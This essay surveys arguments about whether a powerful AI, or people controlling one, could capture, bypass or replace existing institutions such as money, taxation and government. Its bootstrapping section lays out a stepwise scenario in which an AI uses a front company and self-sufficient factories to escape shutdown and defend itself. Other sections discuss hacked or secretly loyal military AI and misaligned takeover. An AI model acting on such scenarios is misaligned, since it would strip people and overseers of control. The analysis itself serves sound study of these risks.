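# Could a Capable AI Replace or Bypass Existing Institutions?

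## What singletons, institutions and coordination constraints are

A singleton is a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and applied it to the possible futures of humanity. The agency could be a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) or a small group of people in command of one. Discussions of either case often assume that the new ruler would have to work through existing governments, courts, currencies, markets and firms. A ruler who depended on these institutions would inherit their familiar limits, such as officials who take bribes, tax offices that do not know what people earn, and orders that arrive late. The opposing claim is that an AI, or the people directing one, could use surveillance, economic dominance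 or control of information to build new institutions or ignore the old ones. Whether this would remove the limits depends on where they come from. A new tax office could be better designed than the old one, but it would still have difficulty finding out what people earn.

### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

Under Bostrom's definition, the agency that rules a singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It can also effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within its reach.

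Bostrom's examples of singletons differ widely as forms of government, but all have the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race. They include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to threaten or thwart. Another example, which has no ruler, is a moral code that tells its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people follow the code and can check who else does, outsiders do better by joining, and it may spread until everyone obeys it. Bostrom counts such a code as a singleton if it is detailed enough to steer the whole of society toward common goals.

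The concept is therefore, in Bostrom's words, "much broader and more abstract" than that of a world government. He also warns against assuming that every singleton would share the faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity, inefficiency and a tendency to micro-manage, though some would. A machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and rule so lightly that the inhabitants hardly noticed. But his note gives little reason to believe that an AI singleton would avoid the weaknesses of existing states. The two powers are part of his definition, which doesn't establish whether any machine could acquire them.

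In the usual account, a machine would acquire them by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines as a lead in technology or other resources large enough to make complete world domination possible. The necessary lead depends on the opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, points out that a technology that would have won the world in the year 1000 might not do so now. Domination can also be much harder than destruction, because the winner may have to withstand every later attack.

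An actor with such an advantage may not be able to use it. In an online reading group on the book, one participant proposed the United States of 1945 as an example, since it alone had atomic bombs and might have subdued the Soviet Union with them. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and industry to Germany a few years earlier. Katja Grace (2014) argued in *Superintelligence 7* that even if the country could have dominated the world, a small group inside it could hardly have done so, because it would have needed crews to fly the bombers and workers to build the bombs. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that hold humans back from exploiting such a lead would not apply to an artificial system.

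### Three accounts of institutions

Economists and philosophers disagree about what an institution is, and the answer affects how hard it would be for an AI to make one.

The economic historian Douglass North (1993), in *Economic Performance through Time*, defines institutions as the rules of the game. He includes formal rules such as laws and constitutions, informal ones such as norms and conventions, and how people enforce them. Organisations, such as firms, parties, churches and regulatory agencies, are the players. People don't distinguish the two in ordinary speech, but one can change without the other. For example, a government could replace every clerk in its tax ministry with software and leave the tax itself unchanged.

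Rules alone are not quite enough, though, because people ignore many of them. *Institutions, rules, and equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) gives the example of American highways where the limit is 65 miles per hour but many drivers go up to 75. In the paper's sketch, the police fine everyone above 75, some drivers at around 75, and nobody below 70. Drivers would gain nothing by slowing down, nor would the police by enforcing the limit more strictly, so the working limit is about 75. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, a state in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. On this account, an institution is a pattern of behaviour that people keep to because of what they expect of one another.

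In a simple model of property, two farmers can each use a plot of land or leave it alone. If both use it, they fight and each gets 0. If both stay away, each gets 1. If only one uses it, the user gets 2 and the other gets 1. The payoffs don't determine which farmer yields. Hindriks and Guala suppose that the farmers adopt a rule under which whoever came first uses the plot. Neither gains by breaking the rule while the other keeps it, and if each comes first half of the time, each averages 1.5. They conclude that an institution is a rule in equilibrium. The rule picks out one of several possible patterns of behavior, and the equilibrium explains why people stick to it.

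According to Shepsle's *The Rules of the Game* (2016), North takes the rules as given and asks how people behave under them, while a rival tradition treats the rules themselves as part of a larger equilibrium. In North's account, a ruler who issues decrees stands outside the game and sets its rules. In the rival account, the ruler is another player, whose decrees work only if enough people expect others to follow them.

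In *Human Social Reality and Language*, the philosopher John Searle bases his account of institutions on collective acceptance. Unlike a knife, which cuts because of its physical structure, a twenty-euro note buys lunch only because people accept it as money. Searle calls a function that depends on such acceptance a status function and gives it the general form "X counts as Y in context C". The status carries rights and duties, which give people reasons to act whether or not they feel like it. Some critics think this account is more complex than necessary. Larue (2022), in *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics*, describes a rival theory on which a traffic light is a traffic light simply because drivers have an incentive to stop at red. Searle objects that many equilibria are not institutions. Crew members who row at the same pace, for example, have coordinated without creating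 an institution.

### What an AI would need in order to create money

Suppose an AI wants to introduce its own currency. If institutions are rules plus enforcement, the AI has to define the unit, decide who may issue the currency, require people to accept it, and catch those who refuse or counterfeit it. Surveillance would help with nearly all of these tasks.

If institutions are equilibria, a decree alone does little to change them. A baker accepts a new currency only if she expects the miller to accept it from her, and the miller has to expect the same of the farmer. An AI introducing the currency would have to shift all these expectations at about the same time. It could use wealth to do this. For example, an AI that controlled most of the world's electricity and sold it only for its own currency would give everybody a reason to hold some, even people who disliked the AI or thought it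 had no right to rule.

On Searle's account, people must also recognise that the coin settles debts, so that a creditor who has received it has no further claim. An AI could pay, threaten and monitor people without producing that recognition. But Hindriks and Guala argue that collective acceptance may consist of ordinary preferences, expectations and common knowledge, which would make Searle's requirement nearly the same as the equilibrium requirement.

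The accounts agree more about how money could be destroyed. Searle points out that most money now exists only as records in bank computers, and Larue adds that if all the banks lost all their records, the money would disappear. An AI with access to the computers could erase the records or change who owned what. But it could not make a new entry count as money once people had stopped trusting the records, so it is much easier to imagine an AI destroying a currency alone than creating one.

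### Six constraints on coordinated action

A coordination constraint is anything that limits how many agents a ruler can get to act toward one aim. Six matter most for a would-be singleton: dispersed knowledge, limited processing capacity, disloyal agents, the difficulty of enforcing rules and making credible commitments, the need for the governed to accept its rule, and communication delay. A state that wants a tenth of every farm's harvest faces all six.

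The central government does not know how much grain there is to tax. The farmer knows that hail flattened the lower field, and the neighbours know which barn has a false wall, but little of this is written down. The economist Friedrich Hayek based his case against central planning on this kind of knowledge. Even if the government collected it all, someone would still have to work through a million reports to set a fair assessment for each farm. North quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who held that a decision-maker's knowledge and computational power are both "severely limited". A government with these limits resorts to a crude rule, such as a flat charge per acre, which ruins some farmers and barely affects others.

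To learn more, the state hires more collectors, who have interests of their own. One takes a bribe to record a poor harvest and another keeps part of the grain. Rulers have always needed collectors, which has given collectors some power over them. Some farmers refuse to pay, so the state must be able to find and seize their grain without spending more than it is worth. The state must also convince farmers that it will take only a tenth, because they plant less if they expect it to take half after a good year. Force doesn't make that promise more believable, and a ruler who can seize everything has, if anything, more trouble convincing them.

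Most farmers in a well-run state pay their taxes without a visit from a collector, because they believe they owe them or because they see everyone else paying. If farmers stopped accepting the tax, the state would need to send collectors to every farm at once. Distance also delays orders. If the capital waived the tax after a flood, the order might reach the province after collectors had already taken the harvest. Electronic messages have cut this delay to a fraction of a second on Earth, but a ruler's orders would take years to reach other stars.

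These limits are expensive even where institutions work well. North cites his estimate with John Wallis that 45 percent of the gross national product of the United States in 1970 went to the transaction sector, broadly the work of specifying what people exchange and enforcing their agreements. The limits also remain when the organisation that faced them is gone. For example, an AI that closed the tax ministry would still have to find out how much each field yielded.

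### Capture, bypass, hollowing out and replacement

People who think an AI could get around existing institutions may mean capture, bypass, hollowing out or replacement. Capture means taking control of an institution to use its powers. A faction that seizes the treasury and collects taxes for itself acquires the registers and legal authority, but also the corrupt collectors and missing data. Bypass leaves the institution in place but unable to constrain whoever evades it, as when a company moves its profits beyond the reach of any tax office. Hollowing out is slower and may involve no plan. For example, the tax office still sends out its forms, but a few AI companies supply nearly all the revenue, and the government attends to them instead of to ordinary taxpayers. Replacement means setting up a new system to do the old institution's job, such as one that deducts tax from every electronic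 payment as it is made and also hears appeals.

The assumption that an AI would inherit an institution's old limits best fits cases where the AI captures the institution. Bypassing an institution avoids those limits, but only for someone who can do without it. A company that avoids tax, for example, does not gain the ability to levy taxes. An AI that replaced an institution would face all six constraints again, perhaps with better tools. Evidence that an AI could bypass an institution is therefore weak evidence that it could replace one.

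### Three routes to extreme concentration of power

Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes three ways AI might put all the important decisions about the future in a few hands.

The most direct route is a power grab, in which someone uses AI to seize an existing institution. Coups and takeovers have usually needed many helpers, but an AI workforce might make them unnecessary. Hadshar imagines military AI systems that obey one official instead of the law, are secretly loyal to the people who built them, or have been hacked. Economic forces could also concentrate power. A government that draws most of its revenue from AI companies loses a selfish reason to look after its citizens, and a country or firm with a monopoly on the best AI might outgrow the rest of the world combined. Existing institutions might then survive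 but be unable to carry out any important decision that country or firm disliked. The remaining route is what Hadshar calls epistemic interference, in which secrecy, the speed of events, biased AI advisers and mass persuasion erode people's ability to understand what is happening and to organise against it.

Power grabs are a form of capture, while economic forces lead to bypass or hollowing out. Interference with what people know mainly weakens resistance to the other two, and Hadshar doubts that it would be enough alone. None of the three amounts to replacement. Hadshar recognizes that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, so seizing one may still leave someone far from controlling the future. Hadshar also calls the economic routes "quite speculative" and says power might stay dispersed for several reasons, including a low limit on how persuasive AI can be, rivals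 catching up, and determined resistance from people who hold power now.

Each route works only if AI removes particular constraints. Stead and Hobbs (2026), in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, identify two that it might remove. Heads of state have needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn against them. Loyal AI systems might replace these people, which would deal with the problem of disloyal agents. Rulers have also needed the population's labour, military service and cooperation, which gave the population leverage. Automation might end that need, and acceptance by the governed would then matter less. Stead and Hobbs do not include dispersed knowledge or credible commitment among the mechanisms by which a small group would entrench itself.

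Extreme concentration of power also differs from a singleton. Stead and Hobbs define such concentration as the severe and lasting disempowerment of most people by one actor or a few. Two rival blocs, each ruled by a tiny group, could meet that definition without forming a singleton, and a democratic world republic would be a singleton without meeting it.

### Rule by an AI and rule by means of one

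*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes takeover by a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) from takeover by the humans who control a superintelligence. Hadshar writes only about human rulers but concedes that many scenarios involve elements of both kinds of takeover.

People who rule through AI face different constraints from an AI that rules for itself. They have to trust the AI, which could be disloyal just as human agents can, and Hadshar suggests that fear of it turning on them might deter some would-be usurpers. They also have to keep agreeing among themselves. An AI that rules for itself has no human masters to satisfy, but it starts without legal standing, property or an army, and must get people to hand these over or find a way to do without them. Regimes often change when a human dictator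 dies, but Hadshar points out that a government run by AI systems could keep a dead ruler's values in force permanently. It is hard to say whether that would be rule by a person or by a machine.

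## Conceptual arguments for and against dependence on existing institutions

The argument that an AI would have to rule through existing institutions is much older than AI, since philosophers first made it about kings. It has four premises:

1. Nobody can rule a large population unless many people comply.
2. Compliance on that scale depends on institutions, such as law, money and military rank, which tell people whom to obey and what they will get for it.
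3. Institutions exist only while people accept them.
4. A ruler cannot produce acceptance at will.

If all four claims are true, a ruler who wants to govern soon has to use institutions that people already accept, even if those institutions have corrupt officials and missing records. The same would be true of a cleverer or stronger ruler, because the argument depends on what the subjects do.

### The argument from acceptance

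In *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1548, Étienne de La Boétie asked why a million people obey one man. A tyrant has only two eyes, two hands and one body, so he relies on some of his subjects to spy on and beat the others. La Boétie concluded that the people could free themselves without attacking the tyrant, simply by refusing to serve him.

This makes it puzzling that tyrants last. La Boétie explains it by a chain of people who profit from the regime. Five or six have access to the tyrant, and six hundred profit under them. The six hundred give provincial and financial posts to six thousand more, and so on until millions have a stake in the regime. He thought armed guards mattered much less, and remarked that guards had killed more Roman emperors than they had saved.

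David Hume's *Of the First Principles of Government* gave the argument a more general form. The governed always outnumber their governors and so have force on their side, which means governors have only opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt could drive his ordinary subjects like animals, but he had to lead his soldiers by what they believed. According to Hume, the beliefs that matter are that the government is useful, that the ruler has a right to power, and that people have a right to their property. Fear and hope of reward are secondary because they depend on what people already believe about the ruler. One man can hurt only the few people within his reach, so others fear him only because they expect somebody to carry out his orders. Likewise, people look to him for favours only if they already expect him to hold office.

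The premise that institutions exist only while people accept them applies Searle's account of money to government. In *Language, Social Ontology and Political Power*, Searle calls it "a kind of pun" to use the word "power" for both a president and a car engine, which works no matter what people think of it. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Invisible Geography of Power*, he concludes that political power comes from below even when officials exercise it from above.

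A weakness of the argument is that "accept" can mean either going along with an institution or believing that it has some right to one's obedience. Threats can make people go along with an institution, which every institution needs. They are bad at making people believe in its right to be obeyed, but an institution may not need that belief. For example, a merchant in a conquered city can take the occupier's coins while regarding the occupier as a thief. Each premise about acceptance is plausible, but it is harder to find one meaning of the word that makes both true.

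Searle would reject the weaker meaning. In *Status functions and institutional facts* (2015), he replied to Hindriks and Guala that self-interest and stable expectations cannot explain property or promises, because these create obligations. If I promise to repay you, I owe you the money even if most people break their promises. On this view, an AI that relied on incentives alone could get people to drive on the right, but it could not create ownership or public office. It isn't clear that the AI would need them. Farmers will hand over a tenth of the harvest whether they feel obliged to or are afraid not to, and the difference affects their behavior mainly when nobody is checking.

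### Replacing the people who could refuse

La Boétie's tyrant relies on his subjects' eyes and arms because he has too few of his own. An AI might not need them, since it could have as many cameras and drones as it could build. Stead and Hobbs argue that machines could likewise replace generals and senior officials, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about everyone who staffs the security services. These people can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government, but loyal machines would do neither.

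Robot soldiers are a serious objection to the premise that ruling takes the compliance of many people. Hume's sultan had to persuade only his soldiers, so an AI with robot soldiers might not have to persuade anyone. But rulers also depend on civilians. If the AI had no robot engineers, the staff of a power station could still cut off its electricity, so it would have to threaten, pay or replace them.

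The reply is weaker against the other premises. A tax office run entirely by software would still collect dollars, which are useful only while people accept them as payment. Institutions staffed by AI would still have to get people to follow their rules, unless those people no longer mattered.

### Compliance without belief

People often do what someone pays or forces them to do without thinking that person has any right to command them. Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, observes that an AI could direct human labour by becoming wealthy and hiring people. Money itself may not depend much on belief. Tieffenbach (2010), in *Searle and Menger on Money*, discusses the economist Carl Menger's account of money as a counterexample to Searle, because it assumes only that people pursue their own interests. Tieffenbach finds that Menger cannot explain the rights and duties attached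 to money, but this might not matter much to an AI that only needs people to accept its money.

Hume argued that fear and reward work only for a ruler whom people already obey, because one man's own force can reach only so far. That reason doesn't apply to an AI controlling a million machines. He relied on a similar assumption in *Of the Original Contract*, where he argued that only consent could have first brought people under authority, because they are nearly equal in strength and even in mental powers. Neither argument covers a ruler who is far stronger and cleverer than everyone else. His point about rewards applies better to an AI. An AI that pays wages in dollars is using an existing institution, and if it pays in electricity or medicine instead, the workers have to trust it to deliver.

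The premise that rulers cannot produce acceptance at will also looks doubtful, and La Boétie supplies some of the best evidence against it. He thought that the first generation under a tyrant submits to force, while their children obey willingly because they have known nothing else. He also says that when the Lydian city of Sardis rebelled, Cyrus of Persia didn't want to sack it or pay for a garrison, so he opened brothels, taverns and public games, and never had to fight the Lydians again. A Renaissance essayist's version of an ancient story is weak evidence about what happened in Sardis. Still, if La Boétie is right about habit, the premise holds only for rulers who need acceptance quickly. An AI could wait a generation, and it might find faster methods than Cyrus did.

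However, the risks of using force could lead an AI back to institutions. Bales points out that people would probably retaliate, perhaps by trying to shut the AI down. They could use whatever AI systems they still controlled, and if there were several powerful AIs, they might ally with some against others. War can bring heavy losses even for the winner, so an AI might do better by trading. It would then have a reason to respect property and contracts, at least as long as trade benefited it more than conquest. This supports a weaker conclusion than the original argument, since the AI would be choosing to use institutions and could later stop.

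### An AI that needs nothing from people

Bales distinguishes power over people, the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power to do things in the world. The four premises concern only power over people. An AI whose mines, factories and power stations ran themselves could do a great deal without anyone obeying it. It would not need legal ownership either. If its machines held a dam and nobody could get near them, the AI would control the dam's electricity whether or not anyone thought it owned the dam.

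Bales argues that an AI has a reason to control people only if it can benefit from their labour or has something to fear from them. It must also be strong enough to control them. Bales calls the range of abilities where both conditions hold the "Goldilocks zone". A much stronger AI might have no reason to control people. If AI improves smoothly, it should pass through the zone at some point. But the zone may not exist, because any AI able to overpower humanity might already have no use for human workers.

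Being ignored by such an AI could still be disastrous. If it sought unlimited resources, it might take the land and energy that people depend on without giving anyone an order. Bales distinguishes incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build a good life, from disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses influence over the course of civilisation. People could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated, for example if they kept the Earth while AIs settled the rest of the galaxy. Both outcomes are most plausible if an AI has goals of enormous scope. Bales contrasts a trading system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, with one whose only goal is to give good advice about a single trade in the next minute. Bales thinks the existing arguments for expecting extreme goals and abilities are speculative.

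An AI that needed nothing from people might still have to bargain with them. Bales suggests that if humanity had sufficiently destructive weapons and could fire them after being attacked, even a selfish AI might leave people enough of the Earth to live well. An AI held in check like this would not be a singleton. An AI could ignore existing institutions completely only if it were both independent of human labour and safe from human interference.

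### The bootstrapping objection

Every AI starts out dependent on existing institutions. Companies make its chips, a utility sells the electricity it runs on, someone pays its bills from a bank account, and someone has legal title to the building that houses it. One argument for lasting dependence is that an AI could never escape institutions it needs from the start. The bootstrapping objection is that an AI could use these institutions to acquire the means of doing without them.

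Suppose an AI earns money by writing software through a company whose human owner signs whatever the AI drafts. The company buys land, solar panels and a chip factory, and robots gradually take over the work. At first, the utility could stop the AI by cutting off the power, and the bank could stop it by freezing the account. The utility loses this ability once the solar panels are running, and the bank loses it once the robots can make all their own replacement parts. A court could still declare the company's title void, but someone would have to physically seize the factory to enforce the ruling. The four premises could therefore all be true when the company is founded, and the AI could still end up independent.

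*Takeover Not Required*, a single-author essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published without endorsing its views, argues that people would help an AI through the early stages of such a transition. Businesses and governments adopt AI because it works. In 2016, for example, Google used DeepMind's AI to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 percent. The best system available tends to get the most work, so the first AI able to threaten humanity would probably already be running much of the economy. It could then take over those resources or use them to build its own power supply and supply chains.

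People could try to supervise the AI in the meantime, but the essay argues that doing so would put them at a competitive disadvantage. Its example is two investment firms with equally good trading systems. One has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, and the other follows its system's recommendations without checking them. If the systems are better than human traders, the second firm makes far more trades and far more money.

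Switching the AI off would also become steadily harder. If a hospital saved a hundred patients a week before it adopted AI and now saves two hundred, a hundred more people would die each week if it went back. A shutdown would also need wide agreement. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected that this would kill people and cost tens of millions of dollars, and the country settled for a voluntary dimming of the lights for one minute.

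This is a good argument that people might hand over control of important systems and fail to take it back. But a tribute to a dead inventor is weak evidence of how governments would act in an emergency, as the essay partly concedes. The essay explicitly leaves out how an AI would build an independent base. An AI that ran every power station in the country while people still repaired the turbines would be very hard to remove, but it would still depend on them.

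For the transition to succeed, machines would have to make everything the AI needs, including other machines. If the AI still depended on people for one essential chemical or spare part, they could withhold it, and the AI would be stopped once its stocks ran out. Courts, banks and suppliers would have to keep dealing with the AI until it no longer needed them, either because they didn't notice what it was doing or because they couldn't agree to stop. By the time they acted, the AI would have to be able to defend its factories. It would also have to keep its own copies and subordinate systems working toward the same aim, because one that defected could do as much damage as a disloyal general.

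Until all of that was in place, the AI would face the same limits as anyone else who uses existing institutions, such as waiting for building permits, losing lawsuits, and buying from suppliers who lie about their stock. The assumption that an AI would inherit these limits may therefore hold only during the transition. How much this matters depends on how long the transition takes, which the bootstrapping objection alone does not establish.

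### Hanson's argument from law

An AI that no longer needed people might still keep some of their institutions for its own purposes. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* that people should care more about sharing a law with future robots than about sharing values with them.

Hanson compares the question to choosing a country to live in. Most people would want a place where others valued their skills, goods were cheap, and the law protected them from theft and violence. They would not look for a country whose inhabitants were weak and stupid, or consult a survey of its values. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, the choice is more like picking a country to retire to. Retired people have little work to offer, so they mostly need their neighbours to respect their property. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that they apply to people,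 Hanson expects humanity's "retirement income" to buy a comfortable, though not central, place in their world.

Many AIs with different goals would have good reason to want property law, because they would need to know who controlled which factory and to make agreements without fighting over each one. It is harder to show that the law would also protect people. Somebody defending Hanson could say that robbing humans would set a bad precedent, since every AI that might one day be weak would have reason to fear the same treatment. But this works only if AIs regard people as relevantly similar to themselves. They could adopt a rule that protects every AI and no humans, and every AI would know it was safe.

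Human societies have drawn lines of this kind. In his reply to Hindriks and Guala, Searle remarks that before federal law addressed the matter, white settlers in America stole land from Native Americans. The settlers had property rights among themselves, but these did not protect Native Americans.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, whose author began as a sceptic of Hanson's view and came partly round to it, sets out when theft would seem to pay. Let V be the value of some property to an AI, C the cost of taking it, and H the value of whatever its human owner would produce with it. At first glance, the AI gains by taking the property if

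V − C > H.

Suppose a field is worth 100 to the AI and its owner would produce only 10 with it. The AI then gains by taking the field whenever this costs less than 90. A more capable AI would probably find more valuable uses for the field and cheaper ways to seize it, both of which make theft more attractive. Law can protect the owner by raising the cost of theft, for example if other AIs would punish the thief or refuse to trade with it. Hanson's argument therefore holds only if the cost of breaking the law keeps up with the growing value of what humans own.

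People could also lose out without anyone breaking the law. *Seek Peace, Not Values* considers the fear that other people's richer descendants will outbid one's own for scarce goods, such as property with a sea view. The same could happen with land and energy. A pensioner whose income never falls can still go hungry if food prices rise enough. Whether Hanson's retirement would be comfortable depends on how much people own when it begins and whether the value of what they own grows with the economy. Another reply, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, accepts that trade is useful but argues that an AI that wanted people to be happy would be far better for them than one that only traded with them.

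A commenter on Hanson's post thought that fair markets might survive if many AIs competed with one another, but not under a singleton. This seems right, at least about the motive for law. A single AI could make contracts only with people, and if it no longer needed them, it would have no reason of its own to keep contract law. A singleton made up of many AIs under a common government might keep it. Hanson's argument thus gives some reason to expect property and contracts to outlast human power, but mainly if power remains divided.

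### How gradual disempowerment works

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control while their institutions keep operating, without any AI trying to seize power. They start from much the same observation as Hume, that rulers need the ruled, and consider what would happen if that stopped being true.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people keep large social systems working in their interest explicitly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do so implicitly, because economies, cultures and states have always needed human work and thought to function. The implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

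Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of gross domestic product, and labour has received about 60 percent of gross domestic product for over a century. If AI can do the work more cheaply, firms that keep human workers lose business to firms that don't. AI workers are also quick to copy, and employers pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for them. As people come to expect automation, they spend less on training for jobs that may disappear, which makes human workers even less competitive. Households then earn less, and firms have less reason to make what households want.

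Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but control a shrinking share of the economy. Growth might be so fast that few people mind. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Culture has also depended on people, because ideas need human minds to survive and spread. An ideology that ruined its followers therefore tended to disappear with them. That limit would weaken if AIs could write, spread and select ideas among themselves. As an early and mostly harmless example, Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the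 training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. People did much of the spreading, so the case shows that a pattern can pass from one AI to another through human culture, but not that it could survive without people.

States would drift away from serving their citizens as they came to need them less for taxes, military service and office work. Officials might not intend this, but they would adopt AI because it was cheaper and less corrupt, and because rival states were adopting it. The state would be hollowed out. Elections could continue, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, to draft those laws, and even to explain existing law.

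The three processes could also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and so shape rules and public attitudes to favour more automation. Attempts to use one system to correct another may backfire. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would make up for lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

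If this account is correct, institutions have needed people's cooperation because nothing else could do people's work, so the argument from acceptance describes a temporary condition. But competition between firms and between states drives nearly every step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, so they are not describing a singleton, which would have ended that competition. They give reasons to think that AI could free institutions from their dependence on the governed, but not that it would enable anyone to coordinate those institutions.

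### Objections to gradual disempowerment

An obvious objection is that people would notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the companies and officials who benefit would have growing power to block them, and that a country that restricted AI might fall behind others. They also think prosperity could hide the problem. These are reasons to expect resistance to be difficult, and more so the longer people wait. But as long as most people earn wages and pay taxes, they have the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. The researchers believe it is still possible to intervene, though they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

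Others might hope that the systems would check one another, with states regulating markets and public opinion restraining states. The same connections can carry harmful influence as easily as good influence, but this does not show that the harmful influence would usually win. Tobacco companies influenced policy for decades, and many governments still ended up taxing and restricting cigarettes.

A deeper problem is who would spend the money. If people own the AI companies and the AIs do what their owners want, the profits go to people and the economy still serves human wishes, even if only those of a very small group. Power would be extremely concentrated, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control. Kulveit and colleagues answer that oversight may fail because AI systems work too fast and at too large a scale for people to follow, and that some systems may effectively own themselves.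 They also cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example supports the claim that owning capital doesn't guarantee lasting influence, but it is weaker evidence that AIs would take over, because the aristocrats lost power to other people.

The mechanism is also hard to specify. Bales notes that many AI systems with modest goals might together disempower people without any of them aiming to, but sets this possibility aside because modelling the interactions between so many systems would require a separate paper. Kulveit and colleagues describe the incentives in detail but do not estimate how strong they are or how quickly they would take effect. The speed matters because people would have far more time to correct a drift that took two centuries than one that took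 twenty years.

Finally, the argument assumes that institutions have stayed tolerable mainly because they needed human labour. Moral beliefs, religious traditions and habits of self-government may also have helped, and these might last for a while after the need had gone. Their effects are hard to separate from those of the need for labour, because every society so far has had that need. The nearest exceptions are states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes, and even they have relied on human soldiers and officials.

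## Design arguments for institutions run and enforced by AI

In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make a new kind of institution possible. People would build it deliberately, whereas nobody plans gradual disempowerment. AI systems would do all of its work, and it could pursue almost any goal its founders chose, for millions of years and plausibly for trillions. The goal might be to keep future decisions democratic, enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, or keep people revering a particular religion.

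Founding such an institution would be a lock-in, an event that largely settles some important feature of the long-term future. It would also replace an existing institution. If the argument is right, an AI-run successor to a government would not have that government's disloyal officials or succession crises.

### What the argument claims and assumes

Finnveden and colleagues claim that such an institution is feasible, but they say little about how likely it is, and they acknowledge that almost nobody might want to create one they could not later change. They also assume two conditions that would be very hard to achieve. The first is that people have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The second is that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance, either because it outgrew its rivals or because most of the world's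 powers agreed to give it that power.

The design responds to how past governments fell. Foreign armies conquered some, as when Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years. In others, leaders died and their successors had different ideas, new technologies favoured new values, or insiders staged coups. A world institution with loyal AI staff who never died would avoid most of these threats. Death may matter less than it seems, though. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which dictators would stay in power only four years longer on average if they did not age.

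### Storing a goal as a mind

Founders of institutions usually write their goals down, which leaves later generations to guess what they meant. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a dilemma that a new technology has created, for example. Finnveden and colleagues argue that with AGI, founders could store a whole mind instead. It might be an emulation (a working software copy of a particular person's brain) or an AI that had discussed borderline cases with the founders at length. An institution for preserving democracy could run this mind and ask it to judge whether, say, software may vote on behalf of busy citizens.

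The simplest way to protect the stored mind from decay is to keep many copies of the data and correct any that differ from the majority. The chance that random damage changes the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. More efficient error-correcting codes need only a small multiple of the original storage. Calculations need protection too, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. A computer can split a calculation into parts, run each part on several machines, and pass on the most common result. For a calculation with w steps, the necessary duplication grows in proportion to log w, so going from a million steps to a trillion would only double it.

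These methods assume that errors are largely independent. If a meteor hits a computer, no error-correcting code can save the data on it, so the institution would also keep copies in many places. Formation Research, a group that studies how to prevent harmful lock-in, accepts this part of the argument. It contrasts digital rulers with North Korea's, who differed in personality, health and competence despite the regime's efforts to preserve its ideology.

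The argument is convincing about preserving data, but an AI with a perfect memory could still change its goals, because a computer can process data flawlessly and still reach a new conclusion.

### Replacing the staff

Human employees pursue status, money and survival as well as their employer's goals. In the proposed institution, AI systems would do every job essential to its survival, from commanding the army to generating electricity, so no general could defect and no strike could bring the institution down.

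An institution run and enforced by AI depends on its AI staff being loyal. Finnveden and colleagues admit that people currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling humans, but they think the founders would face a relatively easy version of the problem, because human-level AI would be enough and its goals would only need to be approximately right. An AI enforcing a weapons ban, for example, would have to stop flagrant violations but would not have to decide every doubtful case as its makers would. A dominant institution could also use slow and expensive methods, such as studying one system's thinking in detail, because it could forbid everyone else from running faster, less trustworthy AI.

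However, that last advantage comes only after the institution has won. Until then, its founders might have to choose between AI they understood and AI good enough to beat their rivals. If they won with badly aligned AI, they would have no loyal institution to correct it. Finnveden and colleagues expect that failing to solve alignment in time would probably end with misaligned AI systems ruling the world.

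### Keeping the staff loyal

Even a well-aligned AI has to learn about the world to do its job, and learning might change its goals. People's values seem to be made up of many habits and intuitions mixed in with the rest of their thinking. If an AI's values work the same way, new knowledge could shift them. For example, an AI that protects the rights of citizens might gradually change its idea of who counts as a citizen.

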